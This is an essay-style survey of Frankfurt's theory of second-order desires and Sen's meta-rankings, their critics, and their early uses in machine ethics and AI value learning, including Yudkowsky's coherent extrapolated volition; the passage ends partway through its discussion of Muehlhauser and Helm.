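# Frankfurt's second-order desires and Sen's meta-rankings in debates about AI alignment

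## Frankfurt on desires about desires, and the objections to his account

People have views about their own desires. A smoker, for example, may crave a cigarette and wish the craving would go away. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt built a theory of persons on this fact in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). Six years later, the economist Amartya Sen proposed a related idea, a ranking of one's own preference rankings. Both ideas later entered the literature on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, or would want, them to act. Suppose a system learns what a woman wants by watching what she does. If she scrolls through short videos until one in the morning every night but wishes she did not want to, should the system serve her desire to scroll or her wish to be free of that desire?

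Her scrolling gives the system a revealed preference, which is a preference inferred from a person's choices. An object-level preference is a preference about the world, such as wanting the next video or wanting eight hours of sleep. Her preference for sleep may be real yet never show in her behaviour, so an object-level preference is not always a revealed one. Her wish not to want the videos is a meta-preference, which is a preference about which preferences to have, or how to weigh or change them. Some alignment writers hold that an AI system should follow a person's meta-preferences when they conflict with her object-level preferences, a claim referred to here as the priority of meta-preferences. Frankfurt never made this claim, and his paper is about something else.

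### Persons, wantons and three addicts

Frankfurt began by objecting to how philosophers such as Peter Strawson used the word "person", which they applied to anything that has both a mind and a body. He thought they had lost sight of an older question about what we essentially are. His answer was that persons differ from other creatures in the structure of their will. Gary Watson reprinted Frankfurt's essay in his anthology *Free Will* (1982), along with his own reply and an essay by Charles Taylor that also takes up Frankfurt's idea.

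The argument starts from first-order desires, which are desires to do or not to do something. People have many of these at once. Some go unnoticed and some conflict, so knowing only that a man wants a drink is little help in predicting what he will do. Frankfurt uses the word "will" only for the desire that moves a person to act, or would move him if he acted. This excludes intentions, because a man may firmly intend to do one thing but do another because a conflicting desire is stronger.

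A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a certain first-order desire. Frankfurt's example is a physician who treats narcotics addicts and thinks he would help them better if he knew what the craving is like. He wants to want the drug but does not want to take it, and he may even arrange things so that he could not take it if the craving came. Another man already has a desire to concentrate on his work, among other desires, and wants it to be the one that moves him to act. He has a second-order volition, which is a desire for a certain first-order desire to be one's will. Both men could truthfully say "I want to want this", and a listener could not tell from those words alone which kind of wish each man meant.

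Frankfurt thought second-order volitions, not just second-order desires, were essential to being a person, though he conceded that drawing the line there was "somewhat arbitrary". A wanton is a being with first-order desires and no second-order volitions. Animals and very young children are wantons, and adults act wantonly some of the time. A wanton may deliberate carefully and reason well about how to get what he wants, but he does not care which of his desires moves him.

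Three drug addicts illustrate the difference. All have the same physical craving and none can resist it. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and always loses his fight against it. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain, but he sides with the desire to refrain. He thereby identifies with that desire, which means he takes it as his own, and acting on it would count as acting on his own will. This is why he can meaningfully say that a force other than his own makes him take the drug. The wanton addict may have the same conflicting desires, but he never considers which he wants to prevail. The willing addict is delighted with his condition and would try to revive the craving if it began to fade.

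Freedom of action is, roughly, the freedom to do what one wants, and freedom of the will, on Frankfurt's account, is the freedom to have the will one wants. The unwilling addict lacks freedom of the will. The wanton lacks it "by default", since he has no view about what his will should be. The willing addict lacks it too, because the craving would move him whatever he thought of it. Yet Frankfurt holds that he takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for taking it. His desire moves him to act both because of his physiology and because he wants it to.

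Frankfurt developed his account to explain what a person is and why free will is worth wanting, not to say which desires are good. In a footnote he warns that second-order volitions need not express a moral stance, and that a person "may be capricious and irresponsible" in forming them. They express evaluations "only in the sense that they are preferences". He also thought people could be as ambivalent or self-deceived about their second-order desires as about any others.

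The paper also contains no rule for what anyone else should do for the unwilling addict. Frankfurt comes nearest to one when he says that a person with a free will enjoys certain satisfactions, and that a person without one may feel estranged from himself, a bystander to the forces that move him. A friend who accepted this would know that something had gone wrong for the addict by the addict's own standards, but would still not know whether to lock the drug away.

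### Watson's objection and Frankfurt's replies

In *Free Agency* (1975), Watson asked what makes a second-order volition any more a person's own than the desires it concerns. Such volitions are themselves only desires, so adding them to a conflict is "just to increase the number of contenders". A person could be a wanton about his second-order desires, indifferent to which of them wins. If it takes a third-order desire to settle the matter, it may take a fourth to settle that, and so on with no natural stopping point. Even if nobody went past the second order, Frankfurt's defenders would still have to explain why a desire gains authority by being about another desire.

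Frankfurt anticipated the regress in 1971. He wrote that nothing in theory limits the series of higher-order desires, and he called extending it endlessly "humanization run wild". He argued that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with a first-order desire, because this commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question. Watson found this arbitrary, because a person can refuse to continue the series without having a reason to stop. He added that if commitment explains what it is to identify with a desire, higher-order desires are unnecessary, since people can commit directly to a course of action without first consulting their desires about their desires.

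Frankfurt accepted part of the criticism. In *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), he called his earlier notion "terribly obscure" and compared reflecting on one's desires to checking arithmetic (Peeters, 2016, *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*). Someone who has added a column of figures can check the sum, then check the check. He can stop without being arbitrary once his results agree and he has no reason to expect a disagreement. In the same way, a person can stop reflecting when he finds no conflict and expects none. By deciding at that point, he makes the desire fully his own.

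Frankfurt's comparison with checking a sum answers the regress rather well, but it does less to explain the authority of higher-order desires. Agreement between repeated checks is evidence about a sum because there is a correct total, and the comparison does not establish what agreement between desires would be evidence of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* describes an awkward case for him, an addict who has drearily resigned herself to her addiction. Nothing in her opposes the craving any longer, and she does not expect more thought to change her mind, yet she still does not seem to stand behind what she does.

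Frankfurt next revised his account in *The Faintest Passion* (1992), where he explained identification through satisfaction, which he described as an "absence of any tendency or inclination to alter its condition" in the whole psychic system. An absence needs no further desire to endorse it, so the regress of desires stops. But a resigned addict may also have no inclination to change anything. Peeters judges satisfaction too weak a test of personhood for similar reasons, and thinks it conflicts with Frankfurt's own picture of persons as active. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frankfurt added a requirement in 1994 that identification be active. In *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, James Stacey Taylor sees a deeper fault in the attempt to base identification on the attitudes a person adopts towards his own desires.

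These revisions changed what "identifying" with a desire means. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) stress that in Frankfurt's later work it means accepting the desire, which one can do without approving of it. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* partly defends Frankfurt, arguing that critics who complain that he supplies no normative foundation often miss that he was trying to explain how a person avoids being passive towards what they care about. That seems fair to Frankfurt, but it doesn't provide a ranking of desires by merit.

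Watson proposed replacing orders of desire with a distinction between valuing and desiring. A squash player suffering a humiliating defeat may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet see no value in doing so. For Watson, a person's values are the ends and principles he would state, when calm and undeceived, as making for a good and defensible life. An action is unfree when what moves the person conflicts with those values. On this view, people usually ask first which course of action is most worth taking, and then want the corresponding desire to prevail.

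The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in 1992 David Velleman turned Watson's objection to Frankfurt against Watson himself, asking why a person's value judgments should have more authority to represent his standpoint than his higher-order desires do. Michael Bratman gives this authority to self-governing policies, such as a standing commitment to work after dinner, because they tie a person's activities together over time in the way that makes him one continuing agent. The problem of authority has persisted through several proposed solutions, and it isn't limited to Frankfurt's account. Any theory that picks out one part of the mind as the person's own needs a reason for picking that part.

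### Taylor on worth and Arpaly on Huckleberry Finn

In *Responsibility for Self* (1976), the other essay that Watson reprinted, Charles Taylor agrees with Frankfurt that persons evaluate their desires, but he thinks it also matters how they do it. Someone who puts off lunch so that he can swim first and eat afterwards is a "simple weigher", arranging his desires to get the most out of them. A strong evaluator sorts desires by their worth, as noble or base, brave or cowardly. He refuses to run away because running would be cowardly, even if it wouldn't keep him from anything else he wants. His objection to the desire is part of his idea of the kind of person he hopes to be.

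Frankfurt already rejects this requirement in a footnote, since he counts a man who forms his second-order volitions on a whim as a person. That may be enough for Frankfurt's purpose. But Taylor has a second argument, which bears on the later idea of identification by decision. He denies that people create their strong evaluations by choosing them. He takes up Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man torn between staying with his ailing mother and joining the French Resistance. Taylor points out that if the two claims on the young man came from his own choice, he could end the dilemma by declaring one of them void. He cannot, so the claims must have some hold on him that his decision did not give them. It is much harder to see how a decision could settle which desire a person should act on than which one the person will act on.

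Nomy Arpaly's *Moral Worth* (2002) discusses a case in which a person's evaluation of his own desires is wrong. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn is helping Jim escape from slavery. After thinking it over, he concludes that he ought to turn Jim in, because he believes that helping a slave escape is stealing. When the chance comes he cannot do it, and he despises himself as a weakling. In Frankfurt's terms, he seems to have a will he would rather be without. Akrasia is acting against one's best judgment, and Arpaly calls this case inverse akrasia because Huckleberry acts rightly by doing so.

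The philosopher Jonathan Bennett had read the episode as a victory of sympathy over bad morality. Arpaly argues that Huckleberry is more than soft-hearted. On her reading, weeks of talk on the raft have led him to see Jim as a person like himself, although he never puts the thought into words, and this perception holds him back. She concludes that he acts for a good moral reason without knowing that it is one, and that he deserves praise.

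Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, replies that the end of the novel contradicts both readings. Huckleberry and Tom Sawyer drag out Jim's captivity for three weeks as a game. They hide a piece of brass candlestick in his food, which wrecks his teeth, and put rats and snakes in his cabin. Huckleberry shows no concern. Clarke connects this with Huckleberry's earlier decision, just after he fails to betray Jim, to stop worrying about right and wrong and do whatever is handiest. Clarke concludes that people need conscious deliberation to overcome bad moral assumptions.

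This is a persuasive reading of Twain, and it should discourage anyone from treating gut feeling as a reliable guide. But Arpaly's general point does not depend on the novel. It requires only that a person's unreflective response can sometimes track what matters better than his considered view does, which is hard to deny. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self (2020)* discusses the opposite case, in which someone does wrong by following a mistaken judgment. Both cases count against the idea that reflection reliably improves on what it reviews. Neither refutes Frankfurt's 1971 paper, which does not claim that second-order volitions are wiser than the desires they concern.

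### Desires that someone else has implanted

Another objection concerns where second-order desires come from. In the introduction to his anthology, Watson asked whether the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whom the state conditions to love their lot, might have perfectly effective second-order volitions. If so, they have free will by Frankfurt's test. Watson admitted that the same difficulty applies to his own theory.

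Derk Pereboom gave the worry its best-known form in 2001, with four cases that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. In each, a person commits murder while meeting every psychological condition that theories like Frankfurt's require. In the first case, manipulators control his decisions moment by moment through his brain. In the second, they only program him in advance, and in the third, he is heavily indoctrinated in childhood. In the fourth, he has an ordinary upbringing in a world where prior causes determine everything. Pereboom finds no relevant difference from one case to the next and concludes that none of the four murderers is responsible. He is arguing against the broader belief that free will is compatible with determinism.

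In 2002 Frankfurt accepted that someone given a new character by a manipulator may be morally responsible for what he goes on to do, since circumstances beyond our control shape all of us anyway. On this view, responsibility depends on the structure of a person's mind when he acts, whatever its history. Critics such as John Martin Fischer, Mark Ravizza and Alfred Mele hold that history matters. Frankfurt had already added a qualification in 1971. He wrote that if another person deliberately made the willing addict an addict, both of them may be fully responsible for his taking the drug, much as two people who each flick a switch for the same light are each fully responsible for its going on.

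### From the free person to the helper

A helper is outside the person, knows less than the person does and has to act, so different facts matter. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon distinguishes two facts about the unwilling addict: he is not morally responsible for taking the drug, and he suffers an inner unfreedom that is bad from his own point of view. Whether he is responsible matters little to someone deciding how to help. His inner unfreedom is a reason to help, and it is the best reason in Frankfurt's account for taking the scroller's wish seriously.

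The regress matters much less here, because a helper need not find the level of desire that belongs to the true self. Most people stop well before fourth-order desires, owing to what Frankfurt called "a saving fatigue". The difficulty returns if the scroller wishes she wanted the videos less but also dislikes the priggishness of that wish. Asking her to reflect again may then only produce another wish, a problem that alignment writers have described in their own terms.

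The question of authority, however, becomes more pressing. Frankfurt was explaining what makes a desire someone's own. A helper who shuts off the feed puts one of the woman's desires above another, and the fact that one is about the other does not justify that choice. Watson suggests it would be better to ask whether she thinks, in a cool moment, that her evenings are wasted, or whether she feels guilt that she no longer believes is justified. He notes that people can be as estranged from the demands of their upbringing as from their appetites. Someone may see no justification for staying married, for example, and still be unable to shake an aversion to divorce. The woman might say "I wish I didn't want to" in either case. If Bratman is right about policies, a rule she has kept for months about putting the phone away at eleven would be stronger evidence than a wish at one in the morning.

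Taylor's distinction instead helps clarify what would count as success. He describes a man who overeats and can see this either as a threat to his health or as a kind of degradation. Either way, the man wants to be rid of the desire. A pill that cancelled the effects of overeating would solve the health problem but not the degradation.

Huckleberry's case is the strongest objection to giving meta-preferences priority. A helper on the raft who served the boy's reflective wish would have handed Jim over. But a decent helper would refuse for Jim's sake, whatever Huckleberry wanted at any level, so the case does not separate what the helper owes Huckleberry from what the helper owes Jim. Watson's example of a man who thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil avoids this problem, because granting his wish to be free of them need not harm anyone else. Whether a helper should grant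 it seems to depend on whether the man would still want this if he were better informed and had thought it through. That is his informed preference, which is a different standard from his second-order desire, and nothing in Frankfurt's paper guarantees that the two will agree.

Manipulation is a harder problem for a helper than for a theorist of responsibility, because the helper may be the one doing it. A video service might gradually bring its users to want to be people who scroll. Like the willing addict, they would want to be moved by the desire that moves them. A system that looked for conflict between these levels of desire would find nothing wrong, and Frankfurt would have grounds to say that they watch freely. His example of the two switches still applies, so the people who built the service may also be fully responsible for the scrolling, and they could hardly defend it by pointing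 to wishes they had produced.

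## Sen on ranking one's own preference rankings

Economists usually describe a person by one preference ordering, a list of the alternatives open to him from most to least preferred. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) objected to their using this one list to represent the person's interests, his welfare, his view of what he ought to do and his actual choices all at once. Sen wrote that someone who had no use for the differences between these things "must be a bit of a fool", however consistent his choices were.

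In the essay, which began as a lecture at Oxford in October 1976, Sen traces the habit of assuming self-interest partly to Francis Edgeworth. In 1881 Edgeworth made self-interest the first principle of economics. He did not believe that the people around him were pure egoists, but he thought the assumption was good enough for war and trade. Sen also attributes the habit to the way economists define preference and utility. Under the theory of revealed preference, a man who picks x when he could have had y is said to prefer x, and his utility is defined as a number that represents this preference. He can hardly fail to maximise his own utility unless his choices contradict each other. In what Sen called "this enchanted world of definitions", an egoist and a "raving altruist" both count as maximising their own utility.

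The definitions rest on the idea that choices are the only evidence of what people want. Sen recalled an examination at Calcutta University that asked him to compare Hermia and Helena in *A Midsummer Night's Dream* and say whom he would choose. He objected that there are other ways to learn about people's preferences and welfare, and that a choice may be a compromise in which personal welfare is only one consideration.

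### Sympathy and commitment

Sen divided concern for others into sympathy and commitment. If knowing that others are being tortured makes you feel ill, that is sympathy. If it doesn't make you feel any worse off, but you think torture is wrong and are ready to do something to stop it, that is commitment. Acting on sympathy is egoistic in one important sense, since relieving the other person's pain also relieves your own. Economists can fit sympathy into their existing models as an externality, an effect of one person's situation on another's welfare.

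Commitment is harder to fit in. Sen defined it as choosing an act that the person believes will leave them worse off than some available alternative. The definition depends on what the person expects, so a man who loses money on a bet he expected to win has not shown commitment.

Sen illustrated the contrast with two boys who find two apples, one large and one small. The first boy tells the second to choose, and the second takes the large apple. The first protests that this is unfair, but when asked which he would have taken, he says the small one. The second boy replies that the first has nothing to complain about, since he got the apple he would have chosen. This would be a good reply if the first boy's choice would have come from sympathy, because the other's pleasure in the large apple would have made up for his own loss. His anger suggests that he would have taken the small apple out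 of fairness and felt the loss.

The dutiful choice is sometimes also the most comfortable one. A woman may keep a promise because she made it, even though she would also feel wretched about breaking it. Sen allowed for such cases by broadening his definition of commitment to include any choice the person would have stuck to in at least one situation where it no longer served her welfare best. He admitted that this is hard to establish, even for one's own choices, since people do not always know what they would have done.

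Sen thought commitment mattered a good deal to work, where no employer can supervise everything, and to public goods such as roads and parks, where people who expect to pay according to their benefit gain by understating it. Commitment might also explain why so many people vote in large elections when one vote has almost no chance of changing the result. He thought it mattered little to ordinary shopping, apart from occasional boycotts, such as that of South African avocados. People may be committed only to a family, a neighbourhood or a class, rather than to humanity at large.

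When people act from commitment, an observer cannot infer their welfare from their choices. But acting from commitment does not require any attitude towards one's own preferences. A man who boycotts avocados may still like them and see no reason to wish he didn't. Commitment and meta-ranking are separate ideas, and Sen introduced meta-ranking because a single ordering could not represent all the considerations that commitment had introduced.

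### How a meta-ranking works

The economist John Harsanyi had already proposed giving each person two orderings. A person's ethical preferences are those he would have on impersonal social grounds alone, as if he had an equal chance of occupying any position in society. His subjective preferences are the ones he actually has, whatever their basis. Sen found this distinction useful but too limited. A worker who makes a sacrifice for his union acts neither from self-interest nor from an impartial view of everyone. Two categories also leave no way to record that one ordering is more ethical than a second but less ethical than a third.

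Sen had proposed a richer structure at a 1972 conference in Bristol, which led to his paper *Choice, Ordering and Morality* (1974). Let X be the set of alternative actions and Y the set of orderings of X. A meta-ranking is an ordering of Y, so it ranks the possible rankings of the actions, whereas an ordinary preference ranks only the actions.

Sen's own illustration uses four abstract orderings. As a concrete example, suppose a woman receives an unexpected £1,000 and can give all of it to famine relief, give half, or keep it all.

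| Ordering | What it represents | Her ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| A | Her personal welfare, including sympathy | half, keep, all |
| B | Her welfare with sympathy left out | keep, half, all |
| C | Her actual choices | half, all, keep |
| M | The most moral ordering | all, half, keep |

Sen described a morality that ranks these orderings M, C, A, B. The most moral ordering, M, comes first. Her choices, C, come next because they are a compromise between morality and her other aims. Self-interest that includes the pleasures and pains of sympathy, A, ranks above self-interest without them, B. Another morality might rank the four differently, and M might even be identical to A, B or C.

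With all three options open, the woman gives half. A and C both put that option first, so an observer learns nothing about commitment from her choice. The observer can see the difference only if the charity will accept nothing less than the full sum. She then gives everything, although she expects she would be better off keeping the money.

Three actions have six strict orderings, meaning orderings without ties, so the table leaves out two. One of them is "all, keep, half", the ranking of someone who would rather keep everything than give half. A morality that praises generosity may well not settle whether this ranking is more or less moral than C. Sen expected that meta-rankings would often be partial in this way. Larger sets of actions make this more likely, since ten actions have 3,628,800 strict orderings and nobody has a view on how all of those compare.

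The same device can recover how strongly a person prefers one thing to another. Sen imagined asking someone for her welfare ordering, A, and then which other orderings are closest to it, much as the police ask a witness which of two pictures looks more like the suspect. If A is half, keep, all, then swapping the top two items gives keep, half, all, and swapping the bottom two gives half, all, keep. If the woman says the first of these is closer to A, she implies that the difference between half and keep matters less to her than the difference between keep and all. Her answers must be consistent, which mainly requires that reversing a stronger preference moves an ordering further from A. With enough answers, including rankings of a still higher order, the method can measure her welfare differences to any desired precision. Sen had worked this out with Ken Binmore in 1975. He didn't claim it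 was the best way to measure welfare, and few people would probably finish the interview, but it shows that asking people about their rankings can reveal much that can't be learned from their choices.

### Wishes, addiction and the prisoner's dilemma

Sen said that a meta-ranking could be based on morality, but could equally express an ideology, political priorities or class interests. It could also express which preferences a person would rather have. His examples are someone who wishes he liked vegetarian food more, someone who wishes he enjoyed smoking less, and an addict who reasons that he is better off with heroin given his present tastes, but that he would prefer not to have those tastes. Sen thought the structure would also help analyse weakness of will, since it distinguishes what a person does from the ordering he thinks best.

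Sen also saw a use for meta-rankings in the theory of liberty. In a footnote he cites Isaiah Berlin's warning about defining freedom as the ability to do what one wishes. On that definition, a man could free himself by giving up his wishes, and a tyrant could free his subjects by training them to want the life he had planned for them. A meta-ranking can show that people would rather have kept their old preferences, but it doesn't help if the tyrant has trained that ranking too. Frankfurt's account faces the same difficulty with the citizens of *Brave New World*.

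Sen applies meta-rankings most fully to the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two fishermen share a lake. If both hold back, each gets a welfare of 3, and if both overfish, each gets 1. If only one overfishes, he gets 4 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other does, each does better by overfishing, so two self-interested fishermen end up with 1 each. Yet people in laboratory versions of the game often choose the unselfish move. Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah suggested that the average player was not sophisticated enough to see that the selfish strategy was the only rational one.

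Sen suggested that the player might be more sophisticated than the theory allows. The player may have asked what preferences he would like the other player to have and then, on roughly Kantian grounds, considered having them himself or acting as if he did. If both fishermen act as though they ranked mutual restraint first, neither has a reason to depart from it, and both get 3 in real welfare. People often have views about other people's preferences. *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* gives the example of parents who wish their child preferred homework to television.

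Sen's two options, having the preferences and acting as if one had them, differ in practice. A fisherman who only acts as if he cared about restraint still has his old preferences and will be tempted by the extra catch. He can use the meta-ranking to think about which disposition would be better, but it doesn't by itself motivate him to adopt that disposition or assure him that the other man will do the same.

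Sen called the device a structure within which people could formulate rival theories, rather than a theory in its own right. He also pointed out that it needs far more information than choices provide. Choices reveal at most ranking C, and they may be too inconsistent to yield even that ordering. Everything else has to come from introspection and discussion.

Sen's framework has no rule that a person must follow the top ordering, or that anyone else should make him. Sen ranked the lower orderings because actual behaviour is often a compromise between morality and other aims. If people always followed M, the top ordering, there would be little point in knowing whether A was better than B. Anyone who thinks the top ordering should prevail needs an argument from outside the framework, and must first say which meta-ranking he means, since the same person may have moral, political and private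 meta-rankings that conflict.

### Jeffrey, Hausman and the meaning of "preference"

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey drew on Frankfurt to develop a similar idea. In "Preference among Preferences" (1974), he treated the objects of preference as propositions, such as "I smoke" and "I do not smoke". A statement that someone prefers one to the other is also a proposition, so it can be an object of preference too. A reluctant smoker prefers smoking to not smoking, but would prefer to have the opposite preference. In *Rational Fools*, Sen cites Jeffrey's paper but not Frankfurt.

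One critic has since argued that Jeffrey's model cannot describe the unwilling addict, because on plausible assumptions a minimally rational person must prefer the preferences she already has. If the smoker preferred to abstain, she would tend to abstain, which she currently ranks below smoking, so by her present ranking the new preference looks like a bad one to acquire. But this argument depends on using one kind of preference at both levels. With Sen's meta-ranking, she can judge her orderings by a standard, such as morality, that she didn't use in forming them. This seems to me the main advantage of his version over Jeffrey's, though he still has to explain why she should care about the second standard.

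In "Sympathy, Commitment, and Preference" (2005), Daniel Hausman sided with Sen against revealed preference theory but argued that economists should use only one notion of preference, an overall ranking that takes in everything the person thinks relevant. They would then study sympathy, commitment and other factors as influences on that ranking. On this usage, the woman who gives away the full £1,000 prefers to do so, even though she expects to be worse off. Sen had said that he had no strong views about the correct use of the word "preference", so long as nobody used it for both choice and welfare in the same argument. Hausman's proposal meets that condition and is probably the tidier way to talk. But it doesn't restore the link between choice and welfare, and an observer who knows only the woman's overall ranking still can't tell how much of it comes from duty.

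### Can choices reveal meta-preferences?

Sen's demand for introspection and discussion is awkward for anyone who has to work from data. In *Revealed Meta-Preferences*, Silva-Leander (2011) tried to recover from choices some of the information these would provide. He wanted a standard that could replace market prices in measures of poverty and welfare, after the economist Martin Ravallion had complained that the weights in such indices had no theoretical basis.

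Silva-Leander gives each person two orderings of the same options. One reflects utility, including sympathy, and differs from person to person. The other is a reasoned "meta-preference", which he defines as shared by the members of a group. An observer cannot tell from a single choice which ordering the person followed. Someone who gives to charity may be acting on a social obligation, or may want to secure loyalties or relieve her own distress at the sight of poverty. Without other information, Silva-Leander treats the two orderings as equally probable explanations.

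Agreement among many people is more informative. Suppose a given option has a 0.6 chance of suiting each person's own interests, independently of the others. The chance that it suits all of ten people is then 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 per cent. If all ten choose it anyway, a shared meta-preference becomes the more likely explanation. Silva-Leander proves more generally that the probability of a shared meta-preference never falls as the consensus widens, and that it approaches certainty as the group grows without limit. He then bases a rule for evaluation on this result, giving a broader consensus more normative weight. Under this rule, international human rights would outweigh the norms of a small isolated community. He concedes that the decisions of a large democracy such as India would also outweigh those of almost any other country with a comparable political system.

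The argument depends mostly on the independence assumption, which often fails. For example, everyone in a town may want cleaner water out of plain self-interest. Silva-Leander also assumes that nobody has coerced or deceived anyone and that everyone has equal power and sufficient information, and he accepts that none of these assumptions may ever hold in practice.

His model also differs from Sen's. His meta-preference is an ordering of options, so it corresponds to M in Sen's example, not to a ranking of M, C, A and B. It must also be shared by a group, whereas a man's wish that he enjoyed smoking less can be his alone. He also assumes that a person whose two orderings strictly conflict will choose both options. A person who chooses x alone therefore cannot have strictly preferred y on either ordering. This excludes the clearest case of commitment, in which someone takes the option that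 is worse for her because she thinks it right. The theory explains when agreement is evidence of shared reasons, but it is little help in finding out which preferences a particular person would rather have.

### Sen beside Frankfurt

Sen's heroin addict resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict. Frankfurt asked which desire the addict sides with, and so whether the desire that moves him is his own, while Sen compared the addict's actual preference ordering with others he might have had. Sen had no theory of the self to defend, so the regress that troubled Frankfurt is little problem for him. He could use rankings of rankings of rankings to measure welfare more finely without claiming that the highest one represented the real person.

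A meta-ranking also compares complete preference orderings and allows for degrees, whereas a second-order volition concerns a single desire, which either prevails or doesn't. The woman who scrolls until one in the morning might rank first the preferences of someone who enjoys an hour of videos and then prefers sleep, second those of someone with no taste for videos, and last her own present preferences.

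Frankfurt and Sen also separate having a preference from acting on it. Frankfurt's physician wants to feel the craving for a drug without taking it, while the player in Sen's prisoner's dilemma may want to act as a more generous person would, whether or not he comes to feel generous.

Sen is clearer than Frankfurt about which standard an evaluation uses. Huckleberry Finn's conscience tells him to hand Jim over. A meta-ranking based on the morality he was taught would put the preference ordering that favors doing so at the top, while one based on a better morality would put it near the bottom. Sen's framework can include both meta-rankings and identify the morality behind each, whereas Frankfurt considers only which desire Huckleberry wants to act on. But Sen gives no reason why a person's moral ranking should count as more truly hers than her welfare ranking.

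## First uses in machine ethics and value learning, 2004 to 2019

Anyone who wants a machine to act on people's desires must decide which desires should count. This problem arose first in machine ethics, which studies what goals or moral principles to give machines, and then in value learning, in which a system infers its goals from evidence about people. Several writers in these fields turned to what people want to want. Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm took the idea from Frankfurt. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong used a very similar idea in work that names neither Frankfurt nor Sen.

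### The people we wish we were

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a goal for a future AI far more capable than any human. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so giving him the box he asked for wouldn't help him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was. This is an informed preference and has little to do with Frankfurt's second-order volition, despite the shared word.

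Eliezer Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" (2004) proposes an AI that would work out what everyone would wish if they had more knowledge, could think more quickly, "were more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer maturing in one another's company. It would act where the results agree. The third condition brings in people's attitudes to their own desires. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts others. The AI inspects Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve. But Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a celestial being of pure energy who hates nobody. The AI predicts that this hope will grow stronger over the years, even after Fred learns that there are no such beings, and that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky would therefore leave the killing out of Fred's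 volition.

Yudkowsky wrote, "We may want things we don't want to want", which could also describe Frankfurt's unwilling addict. But Fred's hope about his other desires prevails only if he would still have it after he stopped believing the myth that inspired it. Yudkowsky is testing meta-preferences against what a person would want if better informed, which is more cautious than giving meta-preferences priority as they stand.

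Extrapolating what a wiser version of someone would want requires a standard of improvement, and Yudkowsky saw that the wiser self cannot supply the definition of "wiser" at the outset. He proposed starting with a person as he is now, Fred, and asking how he would define wisdom if he knew more and thought faster, then asking the resulting, slightly wiser Fred the same question. The AI would keep track of the distance, meaning how hard it would be to explain the result to the present Fred. Yudkowsky tentatively suggested that distant selves should be able to veto things more easily than demand them. If our distant extrapolated selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we cannot follow, that does not justify filling our lives with cheesecake, though it may be a reason not to let anyone destroy the cheesecakes we have. He was much stricter with human helpers, holding that a friend should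 drop an argument if Fred has heard it and still disagrees.

The extrapolation might reach any of several outcomes, each satisfactory by its own standard. Yudkowsky didn't much mind, as long as each would be good to live in. Some early readers were more concerned, pointing out that the order in which someone hears arguments, or her mood at the time, could affect which ones she comes to trust.

Yudkowsky worried more that few people might wish to be better in the relevant sense. If only a fifth of humanity cared about kindness, the rest might agree to let anyone with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. He thought this unlikely but called his evidence for that view worthless. He also refused to have programmers write protections into the system, since that would replace humanity's values with their own, though he accepted that someone might inspect the outcome and refuse to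 go ahead. Frankfurt had already warned that people can be capricious about which desires they want to act on. Yudkowsky's scheme depends heavily on people not being capricious in this way, or on their growing out of it.

A later account, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives a more everyday example of the same kind of correction. A man believes he wants to outlaw green shoes out of kindness. If he could see a printout of his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes and would change his mind.

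### Muehlhauser and Helm's use of Frankfurt

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Tarleton 2010) presents Yudkowsky's proposal as an alternative to programming a machine with any particular moral theory. Designers would instead build a system to discover what goals people would, on reflection, want it to have, which is again a standard of informed preference. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm 2012) makes the link to Frankfurt explicit, citing his 1971 paper and a later essay on caring. Its only reference to Sen is to a 1979 article on utilitarianism, in a list of moral theories.

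Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a genie that will enforce whatever moral theory you give it, literally and for ever. If you tell it to maximise pleasure, it fills the universe with tiny minds that repeat one blissful experience. If you tell it to satisfy human desires, the easiest way may be to rewire everyone to want only to lie quietly on the ground. They conclude that current human values are too complex and too poorly understood for anyone to write down safely.

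They then introduce second-order desires with three short cases. Mary wants cake and wishes she didn't. Anthony, a sociopath, reads about altruism and wishes he wanted to help people. Ryan no longer desires his wife after a brain injury. He wishes he did, and also wishes his desires did not depend so heavily on the state of his brain. This dissatisfaction leads them to propose that perhaps an AI should follow the values people would have if they knew more, had more of the desires they want to have, and had acquired their desires through processes they approve of.

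Frankfurt's idea supports only part of that. The appeal to what people would want if they knew more is a standard of informed preference. The condition about processes conflicts with Frankfurt's view that a person could be responsible for acting on a desire whatever its history. Ryan's complaint about his brain is partly about history. The three cases show that people are unhappy with some of their desires, but they don't show whether anyone else should act on the desires those people would rather have.

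Muehlhauser and Helm's reasons for acting on extrapolated values are mostly practical. Such values might be simpler, contain fewer contradictions and allow for moral progress. Extrapolation might also bring different people's values closer together. For example, if Johnny wants to worship Jesus and Abir wants to worship Allah, and both learn that neither exists, their desires may converge somewhat. Muehlhauser and Helm present these benefits only as possibilities, and they raise doubts about which method of extrapolation to use and how far values would converge.

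They describe individual preferences and general "preference policies" adjusting to each other until the two reach reflective equilibrium, a state in which a person's principles and particular judgments fit together. Higher desires therefore have no priority over lower ones. Mary's policy about cake might lead her to want less of it, but she might also enjoy cake enough to decide that the policy was silly.

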